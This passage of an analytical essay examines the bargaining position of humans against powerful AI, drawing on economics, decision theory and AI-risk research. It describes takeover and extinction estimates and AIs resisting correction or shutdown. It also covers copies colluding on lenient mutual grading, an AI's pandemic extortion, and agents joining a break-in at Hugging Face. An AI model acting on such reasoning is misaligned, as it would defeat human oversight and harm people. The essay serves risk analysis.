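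The history of hunter-gatherers is less comforting. They once had all the habitable land on Earth. Farmers and states took most of it because they wanted it, whether or not the hunter-gatherers were a threat. Those who remain live mostly on land that few people wanted to farm.

Barnett considers a similar objection, that people might be more like wild animals, which lose their homes when someone clears a forest. He replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up with AIs. He adds that AIs might adopt a norm against harming weaker agents because each could one day be weaker than a newer AI, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. The argument about norms is the most interesting of these because it doesn't assume that AIs would be kind. But an AI that feared its successors could support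 a norm that protected outdated AIs and not humans. The Andean communities under Spanish rule could also negotiate, but they could not impose serious consequences if the Spanish refused their terms.

Other optimists point to how species usually treat one another. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish, and ignore plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to kill a rival, but also easier to avoid or trade with one, so these optimists see no reason to expect a more capable AI to choose killing more often. But their examples are skewed, because most jellyfish and plankton live where people do not want to build anything. Rainforest animals live on land that people want, and they have done much worse, though hardly anyone set out to harm them. People could be in a similar position, because they use land, power and water that an expanding AI industry could also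 use.

Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they have if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. In the model, δ is then 0. An AI could make δ positive without fighting a war, by outbidding people for land, energy and materials. People would then lose some of what they had, even if every sale was voluntary.

A critic in the discussion under Barnett's post raised the case of an AI that offers not to release a pandemic in return for a large payment. Both sides would prefer the payment to the pandemic, so this counts as a successful negotiation, but nothing would stop the AI from coming back later with a bigger demand, which is the commitment problem again. Barnett answered that even then, people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create enough new wealth for people to retire comfortably. He added that he had not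 fully defended this claim. It is the main point on which he and Mohseni differ, because a larger total does not determine how it is divided. People gain from the new wealth in the example with equal bargaining power, but they lose when p is 0.9, even though the wealth is just as great.

### When people are cheap to keep

Economic growth might make the resources people need such a small share of the total that an AI would not bother to take them. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, answers this argument. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford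 it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would likewise lose a little energy by leaving a gap for Earth. It would leave one only if it cared about something there, or if people could sell it something that it could not get on better terms elsewhere.

Mohseni's formula supports Yudkowsky on this. Suppose the AI's capability rises from 10 to 100, and the productivity of resources in human hands rises just as fast, from 5 to 50. People then need 2% of the resources to stay at their baseline, instead of 20%. But 2% of 100 is the same as 20% of 10, so the AI still gives up 2 units of output, and the alignment it needs is still 0.84. The growth in human productivity keeps that requirement from rising but doesn't reduce it, as long as the AI values the hundredth unit of output as much as the first.

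An AI might still spare people if it cares about them slightly and its appetite for more resources eventually weakens. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, so it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* likewise puts the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth. Very slight care could outweigh so small a gain. Greenblatt thinks it more likely than not that an AI would care that much, perhaps as a side effect of training or because some other party would pay it to keep people alive.

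Greenblatt's estimates are still grim. If misaligned AIs took over, he would expect about half of all people to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He calls these notes speculative, and they concern survival, a much weaker standard than Mohseni's. He points out that an AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. If an AI didn't care about people at all, and nobody else gave it a reason to act as if it did, he agrees with Yudkowsky that everyone would die.

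In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a sharper split, with either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than let factories cover the planet. Their ability to fight back restores a form of Hobbes's equality. People who can still hurt an AI have some leverage over it, but unlike Barnett's harmless hunter-gatherers, they also give it a motive to make sure they never can again.

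People may want more than survival and comfort. Mohseni considers people who also value control, meaning the ability to correct the AI. An AI with modest goals might happily feed and house them, but it would have a reason to resist correction, which could stop it from reaching those goals. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, the AI can achieve its goal completely, and it holds all the bargaining power. If people with full control would certainly correct the AI, it would let them keep that control only if its alignment were at least 0.67. If the chance of correction were one in ten, the minimum would fall to 0.17.

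## Mutual dependence

In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people pays them at most what their help is worth to it. That might be very little once AI does every job better than people. Economists who doubt this usually cite comparative advantage.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose an AI system and a person can each write reports or repair machines.

| | Reports per hour | Repairs per hour | Reports given up for each repair |
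|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| **Person** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it could write two reports in the time it takes to make one repair, while the person could write only half a report in the time they need for one. If the AI needs ten repairs and makes them itself, it spends an hour in which it could have written 20 reports. If the person makes them in exchange for one report each, the AI gives up only 10. The person works five hours and receives 10 reports, instead of the five they could have written in that time. Any exchange rate between half a report and two reports per repair leaves both better off.

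The person has a comparative advantage in repairs, meaning they give up less than the AI does to make one. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) bases its case for well-paid human work on this principle. In its example, an hour of an AI's computing power is worth $1,000 if it works as a doctor and $2,000 if it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor's hour is worth $200. The AI is a far better doctor, but using it for medicine instead of engineering wastes $1,000 an hour, so the human sees the patient. Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it.

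Smith's argument requires AI to be limited by something that does not also limit people, such as computing power, rather than by something both need, such as energy. He grants that the argument could fail if AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, because they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. He considers this unlikely, partly because chip factories are so hard to build and governments would probably step in. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that readers could take it as an argument for some limit on data centres.

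### What comparative advantage does not guarantee

Suppose a woman earns 20 a day and spends 12 on food, heating and rent. An AI company could earn 30 a day from the land and energy behind those purchases, so it bids their price up to 30. Her wage might rise to 25, but she could not live on it, even though she would still have a comparative advantage and her employer would still gain by hiring her. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise points out that no economic law ensures there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay above any particular level. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

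Horses are the standard warning against relying on mutual dependence. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had taken over their work. Horses could still pull as well as before, but Smith argues that the city land used for stables and the time people spent looking after horses had become more valuable for other purposes.

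Unlike horses, people own land and shares and can vote to tax whoever owns the machines. These are good reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did, but they depend on property and political power, which the theory of comparative advantage assumes.

The principle also assumes that the stronger side trades rather than using force. In the example above, the AI saves 10 reports by buying 10 repairs. If it could force the person to make them for nothing, it would save 20. Russian landowners faced the same choice with their peasants, and they chose force when the state helped them use it.

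### Wages when machines can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to pay once computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work takes computing power that could earn $40 elsewhere, nobody will pay the plumber more than $40 for that hour. This ceiling doesn't rise as total income grows with the supply of computing power, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

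Restrepo also explains why people and AI would not simply divide the work between them, as a quick reading of comparative advantage suggests. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck: the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. If only people did this work, it would limit growth, so computers eventually do it too. People may keep other work to themselves, perhaps hospitality or live performance, but it pays less than the ceiling because computers would take it over if it paid more.

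Even so, Restrepo concludes that total wages would be higher than before such AI existed. He argues that a group of workers could always produce on their own as they used to, so employers would have to pay them at least what they would earn that way. This argument fails if the workers need land or energy that the AI economy has made expensive. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, because AI would also expand the supply of such resources.

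*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is less reassuring. It ranks tasks by how much computing each one takes, assumes machines automate the least demanding tasks first, and simulates four cases.

| How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Slowly, with some tasks always left for people | They keep rising, in line with growth of about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
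| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about three years |
| A rapid burst that leaves many hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

Wages collapse because displaced workers crowd into the few tasks that remain, where labour is no longer scarce. Under Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages fall by nearly two thirds from their starting level. If all tasks are automated, wages then stay at that level while output grows by 18% a year. Scarce minerals or land make the outlook for wages worse. Wages could keep growing if society reserves enough jobs, such as judge or priest, for humans.

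The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Restrepo compares future wages with those in an economy without computing. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse equals what workers would produce without any machines. Workers today earn much more than that because they use machines that cannot yet replace them. So wages could fall far below today's level without falling below Restrepo's baseline.

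People whose wages collapse need not become poor if they own the machines or receive a share of the profits. Whether they do depends on governments, which may also come to need people less.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems have needed human work and thought. Even brutal regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. AI could remove this dependence on people and weaken their deliberate control, even if no AI plots against anyone.

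In this account, firms that replace people with AI outcompete firms that don't. This reduces pay for labour, which has been about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and with it people's influence as consumers. The firms that gain then spend some of their money on shaping laws and public opinion. In the milder version, people remain well off but decide less and less. In the harsher version, they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

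Governments depend on their citizens partly for tax. If workers provide 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike threatens most of its budget, but if data centres provide 80% instead, the same strike threatens only 20%. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that gets most of its revenue from AI profits to have little incentive to give its citizens a say.

Oil states offer a partial test. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Ross suggested that oil money weakens demands for representation by letting governments tax lightly and spend generously, and that it pays for larger security forces. He also raised the possibility that oil wealth does not bring the changes in education and employment that often precede democracy.

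Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They tracked individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Ross's result may reflect other lasting differences between oil states and the rest. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to collect most of the profits. If they are right, it matters whether AI profits go to the state or stay with companies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such income if they already exist when it arrives.

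Several Gulf monarchies pay for their citizens' schooling and health care while giving them little power, so people can lose political leverage without becoming poor. The migrant construction workers and cleaners in these countries get much less, although the economy could not run without them. AI may weaken people's leverage more than oil wealth does, because an oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, while AI could eventually do their work too.

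Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their account, feedback loops only make things worse, whereas in the past people have often organised against a new technology or changed its course. Jedlička adds that people's reactions to the expectation of advanced AI, as well as AI itself, could cause some of the most serious upheaval. This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. But resistance works best while people can still withhold something, as British workers could in 1867, so the objection is strongest for the years before AI can replace them.

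### Why dependence alone does not reward helpful AIs

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tested this idea with an evolutionary model and found that dependence alone is not enough to make machines treat people kindly.

Suppose AI system A spends some of its resources on public health and system B spends nothing. A healthier population can build and buy more of both. Both systems benefit, but only A gave up resources, so B spreads faster. The same thing happened to the helpers who met partners at random. Helping is an advantage only if the benefit returns to those who help. In this case, that means people have to direct their support to the AIs that helped them.

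Lo and Zhao's model follows lineages, which are families of AI instances that share weights or a training recipe. In each generation, which lasts from a few months to a year, an instance either helps people or uses all its resources to produce more instances. Helping uses a fraction c of its resources. With probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, perhaps because of a flaw in the shared weights or a loss of power. In recent projects, such a failure could affect thousands of agents. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

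After a failure, instances need someone to restore them. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their support. The lineage can also restore itself, with capacity h_A compared with h_H for humans. If people give no rewards in normal times and s is above one half, natural selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

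f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is negative, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance against failures. The second term is a deduction for human support that goes to unhelpful instances by mistake, and the third is a deduction for what the lineage can do for itself.

Suppose the chance of failure is 0.02, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.05, and people make no mistakes in targeting. An AI that cannot restore itself then helps 0.02/0.05, or 40%, of the time. If it can restore itself a fifth as well as humans can, the third term is 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.2, and the share falls to about 20%. The share reaches zero when the AI can restore itself about 41% as well as humans can. Mistakes in targeting lower the share further.

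| Accuracy of targeting (s) | Helpful share if AIs cannot restore themselves | Helpful share if they do so a fifth as well as humans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% |

A lineage that helps some of the time does best because it loses less in normal generations than one that always helps, and it still survives failures. Over 100 generations with two failures, perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. One that always helps survives both failures intact but grows 5% less in each of the other 98 generations. One that helps 40% of the time keeps only 40% of its instances in each failure but grows 2% less in each normal generation, and it ends about 3.4 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

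This insurance works only if instances of the same lineage behave differently from one another, because a lineage whose instances all do the same thing in each generation cannot spread its risks. With the same numbers and perfect targeting, selection favours constant helping in such a lineage until AIs can restore themselves about 9% as well as humans can, and no helping after that. Copies of one model often behave alike, so a small gain in independence from humans could suddenly end helping.

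The formula probably makes the present look worse than it is, because it leaves out everyday rewards. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours constant helping if the extra reward for it makes up for what the helper gives up. In this example, a reward equal to 5% of an AI's normal resources would be enough with perfect targeting, and 6.25% would be enough with 90% accuracy. Customers already pay for useful AI every day. But they pay for what they themselves want, and Wright worried that many of them want an agent that deceives other people for them.

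### Why the right incentives may not last

Targeting takes effort, and others share the benefit. Suppose it would cost a firm 2 a year to find out which AI suppliers behave well, and the resulting better behaviour is worth 0.01 to each of 1,000 firms. The check is worth 10 in total, but the firm that pays for it gets only 0.01, so no firm checks. In Lo and Zhao's model, targeting dies out if its benefits are spread equally. Targeting can survive if those who do it keep some extra benefit, but only once enough people do it to change how AIs behave.

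Lo and Zhao treat targeting as something people inherit, so its decline would take generations. The cause of that decline could also lead firms to stop checking AI systems, but within a few years. A public body that inspects AI systems for everyone and publishes the results would avoid much of this problem if its funding continued.

AIs may also become less dependent on humans. In the example with perfect targeting, a lineage that spends 1% of its resources on helping secures a fifth of what humans could restore. Once it could secure more than that by spending the same 1% on its own backup systems, selection favours ending help altogether, not just reducing it. Dependence can also fade without new technology, because a growing number of AIs has to share a limited amount of human repair work.

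In the model, unhelpful AI activity harms people more as AI becomes more abundant, so some help may still be too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameters in which AIs could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough helpful behaviour in 2.4% of them without everyday rewards, and in 36.4% with a reward worth a fifth of an AI's normal resources. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. They also found that complete dependence gives people some protection. AIs that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive the human population to zero, because fewer of the AIs' failures get repaired as the population falls.

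*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches the more hopeful result that a partnership between humans and AI remains stable if governance is neither too weak nor too strong. But its model includes governance as a stabilising force from the start, and Lo and Zhao's results give reasons to doubt that people would keep supplying it.

### How much AI needs people now

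AI companies rely on people to write software much less than they used to. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

These figures can exaggerate how independent AI has become. If a program is unusable until an engineer has found its last serious error, the engineer is still essential even if the AI wrote 99% of it. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is better evidence of independence because it concerns who directs the work, but it is one company's estimate, based partly on ratings by its own models.

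Outside software, AI depends on people almost completely. People mine the minerals, run the chip factories and maintain the power stations, with a great deal of help from machines. They also build the data centres and connect them to the grid. An AI generally cannot own a building or sign a lease in its own name, so a person or a company has to do it. If everyone stopped work, the data centres would run only until something broke or the fuel ran out.

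This gives people collectively a lot of leverage, but hardly anyone uses it to reward good behaviour by AI. An electrician who wires a data centre seldom knows which models will run there, and gets the same pay whether those models help people or cheat them. In Lo and Zhao's terms, dependence is high but much of the support is untargeted. Regulators, large customers and AI companies can more easily be selective.

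### How much people need AI

People can also come to depend on AI. Lo and Zhao apply their formula to people who can either rely on AI or keep the ability to manage without it. If keeping that ability reduces what they can achieve by 30%, and a serious AI failure has a 3% chance of happening in a human generation, selection favours independence only 10% of the time. More reliable AI lowers that figure further, so people would be least prepared for a failure when failures were rare.

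Skills may disappear even before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in abilities that they think machines will soon have. Smith describes a scenario in which AI takes over medicine for ten years and then becomes too valuable elsewhere to use to treat patients. Medical schools would have withered by then, so nobody would have trained the human doctors that society needed.

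This weakens people's position even if AI remains just as dependent on them. Suppose that each side would lose 50 from a breakdown in relations today. If people let their own skills and equipment lapse, in ten years they might stand to lose 90, while the AI side would still lose 50. People would then accept worse terms to avoid a breakdown, much as the translator did after she had lost her small clients. A hospital could protect itself by keeping some doctors in practice without AI, but it would have to pay for them every year, might need them only once in a generation, and would be competing with hospitals that no longer kept such doctors.

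## Agents that can copy themselves

A company can train an AI model once and run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas a hospital has to train each doctor separately. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this a fundamental fact about AI software, because it spreads the huge cost of training over millions of instances.

No merchant, serf or voter could copy himself. If a Maghribi trader's agent stole, there was one thief, and other merchants could refuse to hire him. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a harder case. A homeowner lets an AI system improve the house's internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some agent connected the house to a defence contractor's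 network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues argue that, for the purpose of deterrence, the number of AI actors in this case depends on which ones share goals.

### Shared weights and shared goals

Suppose two AI agents play the farmers' game, and both want the largest total harvest, whoever gets it. Helping lowers the helper's harvest by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so it adds 2 to the total whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore help, even if they meet only once and nobody is watching. The shared goal removes the dilemma, much as shared genes remove most of the conflict between the cells of a body.

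Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that copying an agent can exactly copy a goal that does not refer to whoever holds it. "The largest total harvest" means the same thing to every copy, but in "the largest harvest for me", "me" refers to a different agent for each copy. A perfect copy of a selfish farmer would therefore want the first farmer's grain for himself.

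Copies can also oppose each other because they work for different people. If a landlord and a tenant both use copies of the same model to negotiate the rent, one copy tries to raise it and the other tries to lower it. Hammond and colleagues note that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. Copies that one company assigns to the same task are much more likely to be on the same side.

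Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made an early case that copies would unite. He wrote about emulations, software models that reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains. He argued that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's state when it was most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks, though emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Members of a superorganism could also accept deletion before experience changed their values, so the group could test one saved state thoroughly and then staff a police force with copies of it.

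The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. A group that keeps resetting its copies to one saved state loses much of that learning. Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described, without anyone having to be devoted to a superorganism.

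Neither Shulman nor Hanson had any emulations to observe, but today's AI agents offer some support for both views. Many sessions start from the same saved weights and leave them unchanged, which is close to Shulman's method of preventing drift. Hanson's objection applies better to agents that keep long memories. A copy that has handled one firm's accounts for a year has information that a fresh copy lacks, and its aims may have changed too.

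In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations to trust their clan, meaning all copies of the same original person, more than people trust their families or identical twins. He also expects nepotism within clans to cause more trouble than family nepotism does now, so emulations would need strong rules against it. A company has a similar problem if one instance of a model prepares its accounts and another audits them, because the two may cooperate at the shareholders' expense.

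### Playing against a twin

Copies with opposed goals may still have a reason to cooperate. Suppose agent A works for one farmer, and B, an exact copy of A, works for the other. They will meet once and cannot communicate, and each cares only about its own farmer's payoff. A knows that B is applying the same reasoning to the same facts, so B will almost certainly reach the same conclusion. Each farmer gets 2 if both agents help and 0 if both refuse, so A may have a reason to help, even though under the usual analysis both should refuse.

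Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Let m be the chance that B makes the same choice as A. If A helps, its farmer can expect 2m − (1 − m), or 3m − 1. If A refuses, its farmer can expect 3(1 − m).

| Chance that the two choices match (m) | Expected payoff if A helps | Expected payoff if A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
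| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

On this view, A should help if m is above two thirds. The general condition is 2m − 1 > c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with 2m − 1 in place of relatedness.

Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects. A's choice has no effect on B's, so A's farmer gets 1 more if A refuses, whatever B does. To see the appeal of this view, suppose a gene causes both a taste for coffee and heart disease, while coffee itself is harmless. Learning that you dislike coffee would be good news about your heart, but giving up coffee would not protect it. Causal theorists think helping a twin is similar, because it is a sign that the twin will help but does not cause the twin to help.

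Evidential theorists reply that two copies following their advice get 2 each, while two copies following causal theory get 0. Causal theorists answer that the first pair were lucky to have helpful partners, and that either could have got 3 by refusing. On a third view, the decision is one calculation that runs in two places, so making it settles both choices. Philosophers still disagree about which view is right.

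A developer that trains one policy for both copies causes both choices, and so avoids much of this dispute. Even a causal theorist who wanted both farmers to do well would train the copies to help each other. Hammond and colleagues list evidential reasoning among the research directions that might reduce conflict between AI agents.

The resemblance has to be close, however. Different instructions, different memories and the randomness in how language models choose words can all lower m. A human partner may reason so differently that A's choice is no guide to theirs, in which case m = 0.5 and refusing is better even on the evidential view. This reasoning could lead AIs to cooperate with their own copies and not with people. It could also help copies collude without exchanging a message. For example, two instances grading each other's work might both be lenient because each expects the other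 to make the same choice it does. Agents that can read each other's code could help only those running the right program, an arrangement called program equilibrium.

### When a new name costs nothing

With a 90% chance of another round, lasting cooperation was worth 20 to a farmer, while refusing once was worth 3 and then nothing. This assumes that the farmer who refuses keeps the same name. Suppose A can take a new name after each refusal without any loss, and people always help a newcomer. A then avoids the penalty for refusing and can collect 3 in every round, for an expected total of 30.

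A saves 1 in each round by not helping, so it still gains by refusing as long as it loses less than 1 by taking a new name. The other farmers could protect themselves by making every newcomer help once before receiving any help. A would then lose 1 under each new name before it could gain 3, and its total would fall to about 11. But this rule would also reduce the value of joining for honest newcomers from 20 to 17.

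An agent with many names can also get around a trial period by having the names vouch for one another. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term "Sybil attack" for one party posing as many. Suppose you store copies of a file on several strangers' computers in case one fails. If the strangers are all one machine, a single failure can destroy every copy.

Douceur examined ways for a network to defend itself without a central authority, and found serious weaknesses in them:

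- The network can make every member solve a hard puzzle at the same moment. A machine with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 100 members.
- If members solve their puzzles at different times, one machine can solve them in turn and pass as any number of members.
- If the network admits anyone whom three members recommend, an attacker with three accepted names can recommend an unlimited number of others.

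He concluded that a large network cannot rule out such attacks unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. The first weakness is especially relevant to AI, because some companies have far more computing power than others. Banks and governments already check identities, so such an authority is feasible, but someone has to provide it, and agents that rely only on reputation when they trade cannot assume it exists.

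### Punishing one of many

Suppose a fraud brings in 10, and the police catch one fraudster in five. If a human fraudster loses 100 when punished, the expected penalty is 20, and the fraud isn't worth it. Suppose instead that an AI agent commits the fraud for a group of copies, and the punishment is to delete that agent. If the group keeps the money and can start a replacement for 1, the expected penalty is only 0.2.

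Arbel and colleagues explain the difficulty with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. People blame Anna whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can take it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and punish the one who did wrong, but treat them as one agent in the second case and punish both.

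Shulman applies a similar idea to war. Suppose a country can destroy its rival by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own population. People who care about their own lives would be horrified at those odds. A superorganism could replace its dead members as it built new hardware with captured resources, so the loss might seem no worse to it than the normal deletion of old copies. The example depends on the attacker's ability to rebuild. Hanson also expects that emulations would still fear war's destruction, even if they did not fear death.

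Copying can also make punishment more effective. Suppose 10,000 instances of one model each have a working relationship worth 20. If customers blame all of them for one theft, an instance that steals 3 puts relationships worth 200,000 at risk. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might share a reputation and legal responsibility, and that sanctions may have to target a group's goals or its creators. But a shared penalty deters an instance only if it cares what happens to the others. Shared goals therefore strengthen the case for punishing the whole group rather than one instance.

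The same uncertainty about who has the goals affects efforts to stop AIs from resisting shutdown. According to Arbel and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because some models have acted to avoid shutdown. That commitment might reassure an agent whose goals any later instance of the model could pursue, but it offers little to one that wants to finish a particular user's task today.

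### Trust between groups

Copies that trust one another can more easily act together against everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination within small groups can weaken coordination across society, as when companies form a cartel and thwart regulators.

But copying could also help rival groups make agreements. In Shulman's proposal, two powers that distrust each other form a joint inspection team with copies from both sides. The team looks for banned weapons and reports any violation. Afterwards its members return to an earlier saved state, so they cannot take home any secrets they saw. Hanson describes a smaller version, in which two copies discuss confidential information inside a sealed system that releases only a yes or a no.

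These methods would work much better between AIs than between AIs and people. A person cannot send a copy of herself into the sealed system or restore her memory to an earlier state. She would have to send an AI and trust its report. If she could not check that AI's loyalties, she might be no better off than if she had simply trusted the other side.

Copying therefore seems more likely to strengthen cooperation among AIs than between AIs and humans. It gives AIs with shared goals new reasons to trust one another, but it weakens bad reputation and personal punishment, two of the penalties that have made it safer for people to deal with strangers.

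### How fast numbers can grow

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that copying could produce as much population growth in a fraction of a lifetime as humans have had in centuries. If 10,000 agents doubled in number every month, they would outnumber people in about 20 months. The human population took nearly 50 years to double from four billion to eight billion.

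Copying an agent's files is quick, but running each copy takes chips and electricity. Suppose each agent needs one kilowatt, including cooling. A data centre with a gigawatt of power can then run a million agents, and a second million would need another gigawatt. Once all the available chips are busy, the number of agents can grow only as fast as companies build data centres and power supplies, or find ways to run each agent with fewer chips or less power. The initial increase can be much faster, because a company can move chips from other work to new agents almost at once.

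The same hardware can run more agents or run fewer agents faster. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a computer that can run two at normal speed could run one at double speed instead. The number of agents can therefore be a misleading measure of how much work they can do. A thousand agents that each work a thousand times faster than a person might do as much as a million that work at human speed.

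Rapid copying could also change who holds power. Shulman imagines a government with one loyal copy to watch each resident. The government could use these copies to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

If digital minds had the right to vote, anyone who could register 10,001 loyal copies in a town with 10,000 other voters would win every election there. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who make copies might have to share their own vote with them, so a voter who made 99 copies would leave each of the hundred with a hundredth of a vote. Copying could also dilute welfare payments. A fund of a million pays 1,000 each to 1,000 people, but only 10 each if 99,000 digital minds join them. Shulman and Bostrom propose quotas on copying, or requiring the creator to post a bond to cover the new minds' needs.

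AI agents don't vote or collect benefits today, but they can already pose as large numbers of people. Arbel and colleagues mention foreign networks of automated accounts that pretend to be ordinary citizens and spread disinformation. An official who judges public opinion by counting messages is vulnerable to the same attack as Douceur's network.

### Tying copies to an owner

The most direct remedy is to give every agent an identifier that can be traced to a person or company. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are. An owner could then not escape a bad record by deleting a dishonest agent and starting another. The identifier should also show the model's version, so that a good record does not carry over unnoticed to a system with different weights.

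Owners could also put down a deposit that they lose if their agent cheats. In the farmers' game, any deposit above 1 would remove the gain from changing names. Honest newcomers would lose less than in a trial period, because they would get the money back. But the deposit has to grow with the amount an agent could gain by cheating, so an agent that can empty a bank account would need a very large one.

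Holding the owner liable works best when the owner could have prevented the harm. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Identifying the company that ran the agents doesn't require working out what each of the 700 did.

Some owners of AI agents may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find. Even a careful owner cannot check every decision without losing most of the benefit of using an agent. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a shop worker who commits murder. The employer should pay if it was careless, but a law that could punish only the employer would leave the murderer with no reason to stop.

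Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and sign contracts, and its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. It would own the money and computing power that its AIs need, so a fine would set back whatever goals they had. Its managers would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that shared their goals, and companies that chose badly would lose their resources. They expect each surviving company to behave like a single agent that the law could deter.

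The proposal would make it clearer whom to punish, but a company can lose only what it owns. If it has assets of 1 million, causing 100 million of damage costs it no more than causing 1 million. An owner could also divide risky work among a hundred small companies, which would bring back the problem of names that are easy to replace. Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, because insurers would charge more for dangerous work. A-corps would also give groups of AIs with common goals their own money and computing power. This would make the groups easier to fine but could make them harder for people to control.

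Any such scheme also has to deal with unregistered agents, including models that people can download and run themselves. Arbel and colleagues would set legal requirements for access to American markets and computing power. That could work if banks, marketplaces and data centres turned unregistered agents away, but each could make money by letting some in.

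## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve on their own

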